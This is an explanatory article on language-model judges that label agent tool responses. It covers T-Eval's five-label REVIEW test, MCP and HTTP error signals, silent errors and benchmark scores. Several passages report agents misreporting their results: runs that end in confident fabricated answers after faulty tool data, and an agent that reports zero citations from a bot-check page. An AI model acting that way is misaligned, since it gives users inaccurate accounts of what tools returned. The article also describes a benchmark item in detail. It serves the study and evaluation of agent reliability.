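# Using a language model to label tool responses as success, input error, internal error or irrelevant, and how reliable the labels are

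## Tool calls, tool responses and the ways they signal an error

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that can act for it, for example by searching a database, reading a file or booking a flight. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments. A program carries out the call and returns a tool response, which may contain data, an error message or nothing. The model reads the response along with the earlier text before its next step.

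A language model can judge whether a tool's response achieved the goal of the call, and if not, how it failed, by picking a label from a fixed list. The best-known list comes from T-Eval, a tool-use benchmark. Its labels are success, input error (the wrong tool or wrong arguments), internal error (a fault in the tool or its connection), irrelevant response (output that is ambiguous or does not fit the tool's description) and unable to accomplish (a response that is empty or reports that the task is impossible). Many responses also include a code that indicates the outcome, which a few lines of ordinary software can read.

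### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks whether it is warm enough in New York to eat outside. The agent's software has already given the model a list of tools, each with a description and a schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments it accepts. One tool, `get_weather`, has a single required argument, `location`. The model writes a call to it with the location "New York". The software sends the call to the server that hosts the tool, and the server returns a short text giving the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. The model reads this and either answers the user or makes another call. Apart from the user's question, the example comes from *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

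The right repair for a failed tool call depends on what went wrong. If the model sent "my office" as the location, it needs to make a new call with the name of a city. If the weather service is down, the arguments were fine and the same call may work a minute later. An agent that confuses these two cases resends a bad argument or changes a good one. If the reply is a list of hotels in New York, neither repair is much use and the agent should look for another tool. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) similarly groups the known repairs into refining the input and replacing the tool.

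Knowing the type of failure helps an agent much more in some cases than in others. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 168 tasks up to a failed call, then had five OpenAI models continue from there with different error texts. When the mistake was in the call itself, such as a missing field or the wrong tool, the text hardly mattered because the models could see what they had done wrong. The bare notice "Operation failed." led to recovery in at least 80% of trials, and no other text changed that rate by more than four percentage points.

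The results were different for faults outside the call. When a rate limit made the server refuse further requests for a while, agents that were told only the cause recovered in 5% of trials, while those also told which call to repeat after a few seconds recovered in 88%. Agents that saw only "Operation failed." recovered in 59%, because many of them simply tried again. Xu and Wu varied the error messages and did not test labelling, but the result suggests that a correct label does little good unless it is paired with the right action.

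### Signals that need no language model

Most web services respond over HTTP, and every HTTP response carries a three-digit status code. Mozilla's *HTTP response status codes* lists five classes, three of which matter here: 200–299 for success, 400–499 for client errors and 500–599 for server errors. The agent's side sends the request and is therefore the client, so client errors roughly correspond to input errors, and server errors to internal errors.

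The standard is worded more cautiously. *4xx Client Error* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) says that a code in the 400s means the client "seems to have erred". *5xx Server Error* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) is firmer, saying that the server "is aware that it has erred" or cannot perform the request. In both cases, the server should also explain in the response body whether the condition is temporary or permanent, but a rule that uses only the status code will miss this explanation.

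Sometimes no response arrives because the connection breaks or the agent's software stops waiting (a timeout). The program then raises an exception, an internal signal that an operation failed. After a timeout, the tool may still have done its work, which matters if the call was a payment. Under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), such local errors have no assigned code, and developers should make sure they can't be mistaken for errors from the server.

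MCP adds two error signals. Its messages follow JSON-RPC, in which each response carries either a result or an error with a numeric code. Under the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, a *protocol error* is sent as an error and covers unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors. A *tool execution error* is sent as a result, with the field `isError` set to true and text describing what went wrong. It covers failures of the API behind the tool, breaches of business rules, and invalid arguments, such as a date in the wrong format.

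Older versions of the protocol put "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool execution errors, and developers had to guess at the difference. Model Context Protocol's proposal *input validation errors as tool execution errors* settled the question, using the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. If the rejection comes back as a protocol error, the client software intercepts it and the model never receives the reason the call failed. According to the proposal, the code editor Cursor would typically send a date in 2024 and repeat the identical call three times. The November 2025 revision adopted the change, and its change log, Model Context Protocol (2025), lists it as minor.

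*Errors*, in the documentation of the official Model Context Protocol software kit, distinguishes tool errors, which the model receives, from protocol errors, which it never receives. The specification is a little looser, since it permits clients to pass protocol errors to the model.

This division depends on whether the model can do something about the error, and it doesn't match the labels "input error" and "internal error". Protocol errors include both unknown tools, which are the model's mistake, and server errors, which usually are not. A badly formatted date and a crashed API both produce `isError: true`. The flag shows only that the call failed, so a reader has to determine the type of error from the text returned with it.

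The numeric codes help somewhat with protocol errors. The documentation of Apache Traffic Server, a web proxy that uses the same convention, lists −32602 as invalid parameters and −32603 as an internal error. MCP's own example of an unknown tool uses −32602. Together, the signals give a rule table like the one below. The mapping to T-Eval's labels is an interpretation, since no standard defines it.

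| Signal | Usual meaning | Label by rule | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP 400, 422 | The server rejects the request as invalid | Input error | Correct the arguments |
| HTTP 401, 403 | No valid login, or no permission | Unclear | Log in, or use another tool |
| HTTP 404 | Nothing exists at that address | Unclear, often input error | Check the identifier |
| HTTP 429 | Too many requests | Internal error, loosely | Wait, then repeat the call |
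| HTTP 500–599 | The server failed | Internal error | Retry |
| Timeout or broken connection | No reply | Internal error | Retry, with care if the call changes anything |
| MCP −32602 | Invalid parameters or unknown tool | Input error | Correct the name or arguments |
| MCP −32603 | Internal error | Internal error | Retry |
| MCP `isError: true` | The tool ran into an error | Input or internal error | Read the text |
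| HTTP 200, or `isError: false` | The request completed | Success | Continue |

The file zeph_tools' *error_taxonomy.rs* (2026), from an open-source library for agents, sorts failures into eleven categories. Rate limits, server errors, network errors and timeouts qualify for an automatic retry. For invalid parameters and type mismatches, the library instead has the model rewrite its arguments once. It counts only these two categories and calls to nonexistent tools as the model's errors. Its function for classifying HTTP codes takes only the code as input and returns "permanent failure" for any code it does not recognise, including 200, the code for success. The function is therefore useful only after another part of the program has established that the call failed.

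### Where the rules stop

Rules that read error codes mislabel responses when servers send the wrong code. In *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one commercial vendor signalled "too many requests" with a plain 400 instead of 429, which counts as an input error in the table above. The researchers had to slow down and repeat every rejected call, reasoning that only a real rejection would recur. An error log in *MCPToolBench++* (2025), a benchmark of MCP tools, begins with "Internal error" and ends with the code 400, so a rule based on the opening words would disagree with one based on the code. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examines 833 confirmed fault reports from MCP server projects. In one of them, the software converted a "not found" error into −32603, the code for an internal error. The taxonomy also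 covers servers that return a success response although the tool failed.

That last kind is the more serious problem, because a rule for errors never fires. Li and colleagues give four calls to one people-search service, all of which returned HTTP 200 with no error field:

- With the seniority `vp` and the company size `51,200`, in the format the vendor expects, the service found 28,417 people.
- With `vice_president` in place of `vp`, it found none.
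- With `vp` and the size written `51-200`, it found 160,884.
- With `vp` and no size at all, it again found 160,884.

The second reply looks like a fact about the world but results from a vocabulary mismatch. In the third, the matching totals show that the server discarded the size filter. A careful reader might at least be suspicious of an empty result, but probably not of 160,884 plausible records.

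Tools often return no error for a bad argument when nothing checks the arguments. Li and colleagues sent altered arguments to services from 27 vendors. When the schema listed the legal values or limits in machine-readable form, all 111 bad values drew an error. When the rule appeared only in a sentence of the description, 44 of 61 drew no error. These rates may not apply to other services, because the sample covers only cheap, read-only services behind one gateway, run by the researchers' own organisation. But *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports the same behaviour in 11 of 15 public research databases. Ten of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in the worst case was 691 times too large.

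A tool response can also fail to match the user's request even when every argument in the call is valid. One car-listing service described its condition field as "used or new", though it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, the tested models requested used ones in all 23 calls and got 21 well-formed listings of the wrong kind. Li and colleagues concede that their mechanical comparison cannot catch this error, because detecting it requires knowing what the user wanted.

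### Silent errors, judges and gold labels

A *silent error* is a failure that produces no error message, so the response looks normal. Sun and colleagues used the term for faults in the tool itself, and ran tests with a calculator that returned wrong sums. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, sets three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the information is insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the limitation. The term doesn't specify the cause, so it covers both the broken calculator, which is an internal error, and `vice_president`, which is an input error.

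Agents handle silent errors badly. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into multi-step tasks for six models. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault, although some of those trials contained genuine errors from the environment. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident, made-up answer, typically after the agent had accepted the bad data when it first received it.

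A developer or researcher can instead use a *judge*, a language model prompted to label or score something, here a tool response or the log of a whole run. Unlike a status-code rule, a judge can compare the goal, the tool's description, the arguments and the content of the reply. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), for example, includes a component that prompts a model to look for hidden errors after a tool call, even when the status code is 200.

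A judge also makes mistakes, and researchers measure them by comparing its answers with a *gold label*, the label they treat as correct. The gold label can come from a person, or from an experimenter who inserted the fault and so knows where it is. Kraishan had used a judge to decide whether each agent noticed its problem, so he labelled 100 trials by hand without seeing the judge's answers. On the yes-or-no question, the two agreed in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded, a kappa of 0.69 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). With three labels, kappa fell to 0.47, and Kraishan dropped the three-label scheme.

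Some silent errors are out of a judge's reach however well it reads, because the response contains no trace of them. Dip and colleagues built tasks in which an agent asks a catalogue how many records meet certain conditions and the server quietly miscounts. With no safeguard, the agents gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of faulted runs. A judge that saw only the ordinary exchange left 71.7% wrong when it advised the agent, and 70.8% when the harness, the code that runs the tool calls, blocked whatever it rejected. The researchers then had the harness send extra queries to test an identity that any correct count must satisfy:

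$$N(A \land B) + N(A \land \lnot B) = N(A)$$

Here $N$ is the count that the server returns. The records that meet both $A$ and $B$, plus those that meet $A$ but not $B$, must add up to all those that meet $A$. If the server ignores $B$, both terms on the left come back as $N(A)$, so the sum is twice $N(A)$. Given the results of these queries, the same judge flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs and 13.9% of the clean ones. Giving the agents these flags as advice still had almost no effect, since they mostly reported the flagged number anyway and 71.2% of answers stayed wrong. When the harness blocked the flagged results, the share of wrong answers dropped to 6.1%.

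## The T-Eval review test: five labels, its prompt and its scores

The five labels come from the REVIEW test in *T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023). *T-Eval* divides tool use into six abilities and tests each one separately. Five of the tests cover the work up to and including the tool call: planning a series of calls, reasoning about the next step, choosing a tool, filling in its arguments and writing the call in the required format. In REVIEW, the sixth, the model receives one finished tool call with its response and chooses one of five letters to describe the outcome.

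Chen and colleagues treat reviewing as a skill that an agent needs for its own work, since a tool may be down or may not behave as expected. But the calls in the test come from a dataset, not from the model being tested, so REVIEW measures how well a model can judge another agent's tool calls.

### The prompt and the five labels

Each case has four fields. *Goal* is what the call was meant to achieve, *Name* is the tool, *Args* holds the arguments and *Response* is what the tool returned. The system message contains the instructions and the list of labels, and the user's message contains the case. The model has to reply with only the word "Answer" and a single letter, with no explanation.

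The table closely paraphrases the prompt's definitions. The last column, which is not part of the prompt, applies each label to the weather tool from the previous section.

| Letter | Label | Definition in the prompt | Example with a weather tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | The task is complete and the goal is achieved | The response gives today's weather in New York, as the goal required |
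| B | Internal error | A malfunction or connection problem within the tool itself leads to failure | The response reports that the weather service is offline |
| C | Input error | The tool does not suit the query, or the arguments are incorrect or inadequate for the task | The location in the call was "my office" |
| D | Irrelevant response | The output does not match what the tool's description promises, or it is ambiguous | The response is a list of hotels |
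| E | Unable to accomplish | The response indicates that the task is impossible, or the response is empty | The response states that no weather station covers this place |

Success depends on the goal of the call, which makes it a stricter label than an HTTP 200 or `isError: false`.

Input error covers both a wrong tool and a wrong argument, so an agent can't determine from the letter C alone which of the two to change.

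The definition of irrelevant response refers to the tool's description, but the prompt doesn't include one. The judge has to guess what the tool is supposed to return from its name alone, such as `FilmDouban.print_detail`. This is probably easy enough for most of T-Eval's tools, but it may not be for a company's internal tools, whose names may mean nothing to an outsider. The researchers wrote detailed documentation for every tool and included it in the prompts of several of their other tests, so a developer who adapts REVIEW could add the description as a fifth field.

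The judge doesn't receive the user's original request or the earlier steps of the run, so it has to take the stated goal as given. If the agent misread the request and set the wrong goal, a call that achieves that goal still counts as a success under this prompt.

T-Eval's review test has five labels: success, input error, internal error, irrelevant response and unable to accomplish. A summary that omits the last one describes a different task. Tools often return nothing, or a message that nothing exists, and a judge without that label has to choose one of the other four for those responses. Different judges may well choose differently, and scores from a four-label version are not comparable with T-Eval's.

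### Why "success" does not mean that the data are true

The prompt ends with a note that the place, date and id in the arguments and the response are correct. It instructs the judge not to base its verdict on them.

The paper gives no reason for this note, but there are several possible reasons. The responses are recordings, so a date that made sense when the researchers made the call may look wrong to a model that takes the test a year later. A model also can't check whether a string of digits is a real hotel id. And the researchers had already tried to prevent invented details by requiring, in their prompts for writing the user requests, that all information, especially ids, be real.

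For a benchmark, this is a reasonable way to prevent spurious objections, but it narrows what the label means. Suppose the goal is to find flights from Boston to Denver on 3 June, but the agent enters 3 July and the tool returns a list of flights for 3 July. By the definition of input error, the answer is C. But if the judge takes the note literally, the date is assumed to be correct and nothing else is wrong, so the answer is A.

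In a working system, dates and ids are among the arguments that most need checking. As the previous section described, the code editor Cursor tended to send flight searches with a date in the wrong year. A developer who copies the REVIEW prompt into an agent would be telling the judge to ignore such mistakes unless the tool returned an error. It would be safer to delete the note, give the judge today's date and let it compare ids with those in earlier responses.

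Even if the note were deleted, a "success" label would show at most that the response looks like what the goal required. The data could still be false, since a silent error may leave no trace in the four fields.

### A worked example

The paper gives one REVIEW case in full. The goal is to print the details of the film "The Battle at Lake Changjin". The tool is `FilmDouban.print_detail`, which looks up films on Douban, a Chinese review site. The argument `film_name` is "Inception", and the response is a short message that the tool cannot find a film named Inception.

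Success is easy to rule out, because the response contains no details of any film.

Internal error is unlikely. The tool accepted the request, ran a search and returned a clear message, with no sign of a crash or a lost connection. A fault is still possible, because *Inception* is so famous that a film database should include it. The site may list the film under its Chinese title, or the search may have failed and returned no results without reporting an error. But even a tool that worked perfectly would not have achieved the goal with this argument, so a fault in the tool would not explain the failure.

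"Not found" is a normal reply from any lookup tool, and this one is unambiguous and refers to the exact film in the call, which counts against labelling it an irrelevant response. The argument for that label is that the tool is meant to print details and printed none.

"Unable to accomplish" (E) is a more plausible label. A judge that reads only the response will see a message that the tool cannot do what the call requested, which is close to the wording of E. But the response concerns *Inception*, and the task concerns *The Battle at Lake Changjin*. No one has searched for that film yet, so the response is not evidence that its details are impossible to find.

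The remaining label, input error (C), fits well because the argument names the wrong film, and the definition covers arguments that are incorrect for the task. The note about places, dates and ids doesn't exempt the argument, since a film title is none of these. C is also the most useful label for the agent, which can then repeat the call with the right title. An agent that received E might give up or look for another film database.

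The paper's figure shows the question without its gold label, so C is inferred from the definitions. The gold labels must be in the released data files, because anyone who downloads them can run the scoring program.

If the argument had been "The Battle at Lake Changjin" and the tool had failed to find that film, E would be the natural choice. If the argument had been "Inception" and the tool had returned a full page about *Inception*, the answer would still be C, but the mistake would be much easier to miss because the response would match the argument. A judge without the goal field would have no reason to pick anything but success.

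### How the researchers made the cases

Chen and colleagues chose 15 reliably available tools for research, travel, entertainment, the web, daily life and finance, and wrote the documentation themselves. For each batch, they sampled two or three tools and had GPT-3.5 write requests that needed all of them. GPT-4 then revised the requests to make them more feasible and varied.

Three agents, all running on GPT-3.5, carried out the requests. A planner decided on the next step, an executor wrote and ran the tool call, and a reviewer judged whether the response completed the step. Human annotators then checked the results in two rounds and kept 553 of about 1,500 solutions. The 487 REVIEW cases come from this material. The tool responses are recorded, so every model is tested on the same ones and an outage in a live service during testing can't affect the scores.

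The paper is much less clear about where the gold labels came from. The reviewer agent produced an explanation and a true-or-false verdict on whether the task was finished, but did not choose among the five labels. A person or program must have converted those verdicts into letters or assigned the letters from scratch, and the paper doesn't describe that step. It also doesn't report how often two annotators agreed on a label, which would matter a lot for cases like the film lookup, where C and E both arguably fit.

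GPT-3.5 later took the REVIEW test, and its answers differed from the gold labels in about a quarter of cases. This is some indirect evidence that the labels are not simply GPT-3.5's own opinions. If they were, it should have scored much higher, although the annotation and test prompts were different and a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

The researchers also don't explain how they chose the 487 cases. The solutions contain 5.8 calls on average, or more than 3,000 in all, so the researchers used only about one in seven. The annotators were filtering for valid solutions, so most of the calls in them probably worked. But a valid solution can include a failed call that the agent later repaired, and the film lookup may be one of these. The researchers may also have written some failures on purpose.

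T-Eval's choice of tools probably limits how far its scores carry over to other settings. T-Eval deliberately avoided unreliable services and thin documentation so that a model's score would reflect its ability and not the quality of the tools. A judge in a working system has to deal with both. The ignored filters and misleading error codes described in the previous section come from services with defects of this kind.

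### Scoring and sampling error

A model gets 1 for a case if its letter matches the gold label, and 0 otherwise. Its score is the percentage of matches:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{487}\sum_{i=1}^{487} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here $y_i$ is the gold label of case $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer, and the bracket is 1 when they are equal and 0 otherwise. Mistaking an internal error for an input error therefore lowers the score as much as mistaking a failure for a success, although the second error is usually worse for an agent. Other measures can separate the two.

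With 487 cases, chance has a noticeable effect on the scores. If $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ is the number of cases, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For GPT-4, which got 94.5% right, this gives $1.96\sqrt{0.945 \times 0.055 / 487} \approx 0.020$, or two percentage points either way. For GPT-3.5, at 75.6%, it gives just under four. These margins are somewhat too narrow because the formula assumes that the cases are independent. The REVIEW cases share 15 tools, so a model that misunderstands one tool may get a whole group of cases wrong.

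A model that picked letters at random, with equal probability, would score about 20. This low baseline may be the wrong one, because a model that always answered A, the label for success, would score whatever percentage of the cases are successes. If 55% of them were, it would score 55 without reading anything. The paper doesn't report how many cases carry each label, so it is hard to interpret a middling score.

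### The scores of December 2023

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models in the first ten days of December 2023. The commercial models were `gpt-4-1106-preview`, `gpt-3.5-turbo-16k` and `claude-2.1`. The table gives eleven models' REVIEW scores, with margins from the formula above, and their averages over all six T-Eval tests. The number at the end of an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

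| Model | REVIEW score | 95% margin | T-Eval average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.5 | ±2.0 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-72B | 80.3 | ±3.5 | 71.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6 | ±3.8 | 84.0 |
| WizardLM-13B | 71.5 | ±4.0 | 49.0 |
| Claude 2 | 70.4 | ±4.1 | 78.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | ±4.3 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 62.8 | ±4.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 61.6 | ±4.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 56.9 | ±4.4 | 66.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 38.6 | ±4.3 | 27.4 |
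| WizardLM-70B | 28.7 | ±4.0 | 44.2 |

GPT-4 was far ahead, with 27 wrong answers against 96 for the runner-up. The order just below it is less certain. Qwen-72B led GPT-3.5 by 4.7 points and GPT-3.5 led Claude 2 by 5.2, but neither gap is quite statistically significant if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. All the models answered the same questions, so a case-by-case comparison could settle the order, but the paper reports only totals.

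Most of the small open models scored between about 40 and 60. The nine with six or seven billion parameters ranged from 38.6 to 63.2. All of these models clearly did better than choosing letters at random, but without the label counts we can't tell how many would beat always answering A.

A model's T-Eval average often doesn't predict its REVIEW score. GPT-3.5 came within 2.4 points of GPT-4 on the average and beat it on some of the other tests, but trailed it by almost 19 points on REVIEW. WizardLM-13B had a poor average but reviewed responses about as well as Claude 2. Format explains part of this. Several of the other tests require JSON, a strict data format that small models of the time often got wrong, while REVIEW needs only one letter. LLaMA2-7B scored 0.2 on writing tool calls in JSON and 38.6 on REVIEW. But format can't explain the REVIEW gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since both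 wrote JSON well. At least for these models, skill at calling tools didn't reliably indicate skill at judging the responses, so a developer choosing a judge would have done better to look at the REVIEW scores alone.

Larger models did not reliably score higher on REVIEW either. The researchers report that performance rises steadily with model size, and the T-Eval averages of the Qwen and LLaMA2 families fit that pattern. On REVIEW, however, Qwen-14B scored slightly below Qwen-7B, a difference within sampling error, and WizardLM-70B scored 43 points below WizardLM-13B, a difference too large for sampling error to explain. The paper takes WizardLM-70B's generally weak results as a sign that training data matter as well as size. Because REVIEW is a multiple-choice test, the model may also have often failed to answer in the required form; the researchers mention elsewhere that unreadable answers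 can distort scores. But this explanation is uncertain too, because WizardLM-13B and Qwen-72B also did badly on a test of following a simple text format and still did well on REVIEW.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models tend to be worse at reviewing responses than at planning, but this compares scores on two different scales. Plans get partial credit for resembling the gold plan, while REVIEW answers are marked either right or wrong. The best model in the table also scored higher on reviewing (94.5) than on planning (88.9 at most). Their other conclusion, that reviewing deserves more attention, seems right.

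### Scores since then

The scores above are now mainly of historical interest. In *ToLeaP* (2025), a different group, Chen, Song and colleagues, reran T-Eval and other tool-use benchmarks on 41 models. Of the open models they tested, Qwen2.5-32B scored 86.86 on REVIEW, Qwen2.5-3B 73.31, Qwen2.5-7B 72.90 and Qwen2.5-14B 64.27. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 487 (423/487 for the 32B model), which suggests that the group used the full set.

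The small models had improved a lot. A 3B model did about as well as GPT-3.5 had in 2023, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an inexpensive judge for every tool response. However, none of the four matched the old GPT-4, and the 14B model again did worse than the 7B one, this time by more than sampling error would explain.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen2.5 model further trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, scored 16.63. That is slightly below the 20 expected from random letters and 70 points below Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size and family. It is more likely that the model wrote pages of reasoning where the scoring program expected a single letter than that the extra training destroyed its ability to recognise a failed tool call, but the published score isn't enough to tell. Chen, Song and colleagues offer a different explanation for the poor results of reasoning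 models on tool-use benchmarks in general. They say the models' thinking was either flawed, or sound but not properly carried over into the answer. A low REVIEW score can reflect something other than bad judgement, so it is worth reading a few of the raw answers before rejecting a model.

The same group found an error in T-Eval's template for the LLaMA-2 family. To run an open model, the test software has to wrap each message in the markers the model learned in training. In this template, the marker that closes the user's turn had a backslash instead of a forward slash. Models can be sensitive to such details, so the LLaMA2 scores in the table may be too low if the researchers used this template.

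Some of REVIEW's gold labels may also be wrong. Chen, Song and colleagues examined the failures of many models on several benchmarks and traced at least 10% of them to inaccurate information in the benchmark, but they don't give a separate figure for REVIEW. The proportion could be much higher for a strong judge, which makes fewer mistakes of its own but still loses points when it answers correctly and the gold label is wrong. If 3% of REVIEW's labels were wrong, a flawless judge would score 97, and GPT-4's 2023 score would be within three points of that maximum.

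That leaves little room for higher scores. The test can still show that a small or modified model is unfit to judge tool responses, and researchers continue to use it this way. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) included all 487 REVIEW cases in its study of models compressed to save memory. Storing each of a model's weights in four bits lowered its results on tool use and workflow generation by only 1–3%. That range covers a group of tests, so the effect on REVIEW alone could be larger or smaller. CRITICTOOL, a later benchmark with deliberately inserted errors, also reuses T-Eval's data.

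There appear to be no published REVIEW scores for models released in 2026, including the leading commercial ones. These models are unlikely to do worse than a model from 2023, but a high score would be of little use in comparing them with one another.

The data and code are public, so anyone can run the test to get a current score. The project's code repository, OpenCompass' *T-Eval* (2023), added a Chinese version in January 2024 and a new release of the data that February, so new scores may not be strictly comparable with the paper's. The February release also includes a subset one-fifth the size of the full benchmark, for faster testing. If the subset contains one-fifth of the REVIEW cases, it has about 97, and the margin of error for a model at GPT-3.5's level grows from about four points to more than eight.

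## Where the labels overlap, and how other label sets divide errors

T-Eval scores each tool response as if it had exactly one correct label, but its definitions don't guarantee this. "Input error" and "internal error" refer to the cause of a failure, while "irrelevant response" and "unable to accomplish" describe what the tool returned, whatever the cause. One response can therefore fit a label of each type, as when a film tool finds nothing because the agent asked for the wrong film.

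Sometimes one more test would show which label is right. In other cases, two labels fit even when all the facts are known, and the choice between them can only be a matter of convention.

### Four responses that fit more than one label

Suppose an agent looks up a hotel reservation by a valid id, and the tool replies that no such reservation exists. The reply's wording fits "unable to accomplish". If the reservation is in another system, the agent chose the wrong tool, which is an input error. If the tool's database has lost the record, that is an internal error. The tool's documentation may show which reservations it covers. If it should cover this one, the agent can look up another that it knows is in the database. A second failure would suggest that the tool is broken or expects ids in a different format.

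*Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that got a similar case wrong. A smart-home tool's schema said to identify a device by its id, but the tool didn't work that way and always replied that the device was not present. The judge attributed the error to the agent not giving a proper device name. The judge's prompt included the schema, so it could have checked that the agent had followed it, but the tool's reply was worded as if the argument were wrong.

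In the second case, an agent sends a flight tool the date "3rd June" and the server crashes with an HTTP 500. If an identical call works a minute later, the crash was a temporary internal error. If it fails again, either the date or a long outage could be the cause. Retrying with the date as "2026-06-03" is more informative. If that call succeeds, the agent should treat the first failure as an input error. "Internal error" is also correct, because a sound server would have rejected the bad date without crashing, and the server's developers would want that label in their records.

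In the third case, the tool correctly answers the wrong question. The goal is today's weather in Portland, Maine, the argument is "Portland", and the tool returns an accurate report for Portland, Oregon. "Input error" fits because the argument was inadequate for the task. "Irrelevant response" fits if the documentation says the tool will ask about ambiguous names. A judge even has some reason to choose "success", given T-Eval's note that places in the arguments and response are correct. Repeating the same call would not help decide between the labels, but adding "Maine" would. If the tool still returned the Oregon report, the fault would be in the tool, because it would be ignoring part of the argument.

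Finally, an agent asks a calendar tool for Friday's meetings and gets an empty list because there are none. This is a success because the agent found out what is on Friday, but "unable to accomplish" also fits because the response is empty. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a method for analysing agent failures, likewise counts an empty result as a failed execution, along with timeouts and HTTP errors. The prompt that Wang and colleagues use has an exception for commands such as `mkdir`, which creates a folder and returns nothing, so the judge should give their empty responses full marks.

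An agent can check an empty calendar result by querying a day that it knows has a meeting. This check is useful because "nothing found" replies are sometimes false. A hospital tool that Wang and colleagues tested returned "No appointments found." even when the patient's name and the date were right, and their system learned to tell agents that this reply was inconclusive. In an example from *COCOABENCH* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, an agent requested a paper's citations and the website returned a bot-check page. The agent found no citation figures there and reported zero citations.

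### Tracing a symptom back to its source

A failed call has a symptom (the error that an observer sees) and a source (the point where the process first went wrong). *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how often the two differ. It tested seven models on tasks that each needed one call to a simulated tool whose correct output was fixed in advance. It then planted faults in four places: the tools' names and descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output and the execution environment. The models succeeded on 97.9% of the clean tasks on average, but on 45.5% of those with faults in the tool's output.

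A program with fixed rules, not a judge, labels each failure. It makes its checks in this order:

1. Did the model make a call?
2. Is the call in a valid format?
3. Does the tool's name match an existing tool?
4. Is it the right tool?
5. Are the required arguments present?
6. Do their values match the correct ones?
7. Did the call succeed, and did the model draw the right conclusion from what came back?

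The first failed check gives the symptom. For each type of planted fault, the researchers listed the errors it should cause directly and the indirect errors that may follow. If the symptom is one of the indirect errors, the program looks for the earliest stage that could have led to it and records that stage as the source. For example, a model confused by altered tool names may choose the wrong tool and then fill in arguments for that tool. The symptom is incorrect arguments, and the source is the choice of tool. The paper doesn't explain why the symptom in this example isn't the wrong tool, since the choice of tool is checked before the arguments.

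| Where the researchers planted the fault | Failed cases | Symptom and source differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 247 | 35.2% |
| User's request | 917 | 10.8% |
| Tool's output | 2,198 | 0.3% |
| Execution environment | 944 | 63.8% |

Pooled, the two differ in about 18% of failures, but that figure would change with the mix of planted faults.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the 63.8% arises because messages from the execution environment arrive late, so they can expose earlier mistakes in the choice of tool or arguments. Their other figures don't fit this explanation. The program traced 97.6% of the failures in this group to the runtime stage, so at most 2.4% can have come from an earlier mistake. This means that in at least 61% of the failures in the group, the source was a runtime failure but the symptom was something else. A judge that relied on such symptoms could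 easily tell an agent to change arguments that were fine.

The researchers also tested whether the recorded sources were real causes, by checking whether correcting the output at the source would make the task succeed. They did this for 98 failures. The correction worked in all 48 cases with a single error and in 23 of the 28 with knock-on errors. It worked in none of the 22 cases with several independent errors, where correcting one source could not be enough. It also failed for all the runtime failures, which require a second decision after the tool has run. The evidence that the sources are correct is therefore weakest for the group with the largest gap between symptom and source.

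Knowing the source of an error can help in choosing a better repair. When faults in the user's request made GPT-5.4 mini choose the wrong tool, it solved 21 of 30 tasks with or without extra instructions on filling in arguments. When altered tool names were the problem, listing familiar names beside the altered ones raised its score from 21 to 30 out of 30.

These rules can't replace a judge in a working system, because applying them requires knowing the right tool, the right arguments and the type of planted fault. They are useful for making gold labels for testing a judge.

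In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead found the source of each error by experiment. They gave models the same questions several times, adding one part of the tool-use process at a time, and noted when each answer first went wrong. One small model, Qwen3-4B, gave 1,198 wrong answers to school maths problems with distracting text. About 21% were wrong even without tools, while 59% first went wrong when the researchers added the tool-calling procedure with a tool that did nothing useful. This method requires a correct answer and several runs for every question, but no planted fault in the tool. The paper classifies symptoms separately, using six labels.

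Symptoms are even less reliable for telling where an error began in long runs with many calls. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), annotators gave each run 2.9 symptom labels on average. Each common symptom had between 4 and 11 origins, counted as combinations of a phase and a part of the system. For instance, "incorrect verification" covered both a checker that approved an invented fact and one that approved a solution to the wrong task.

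### What other label sets include and leave out

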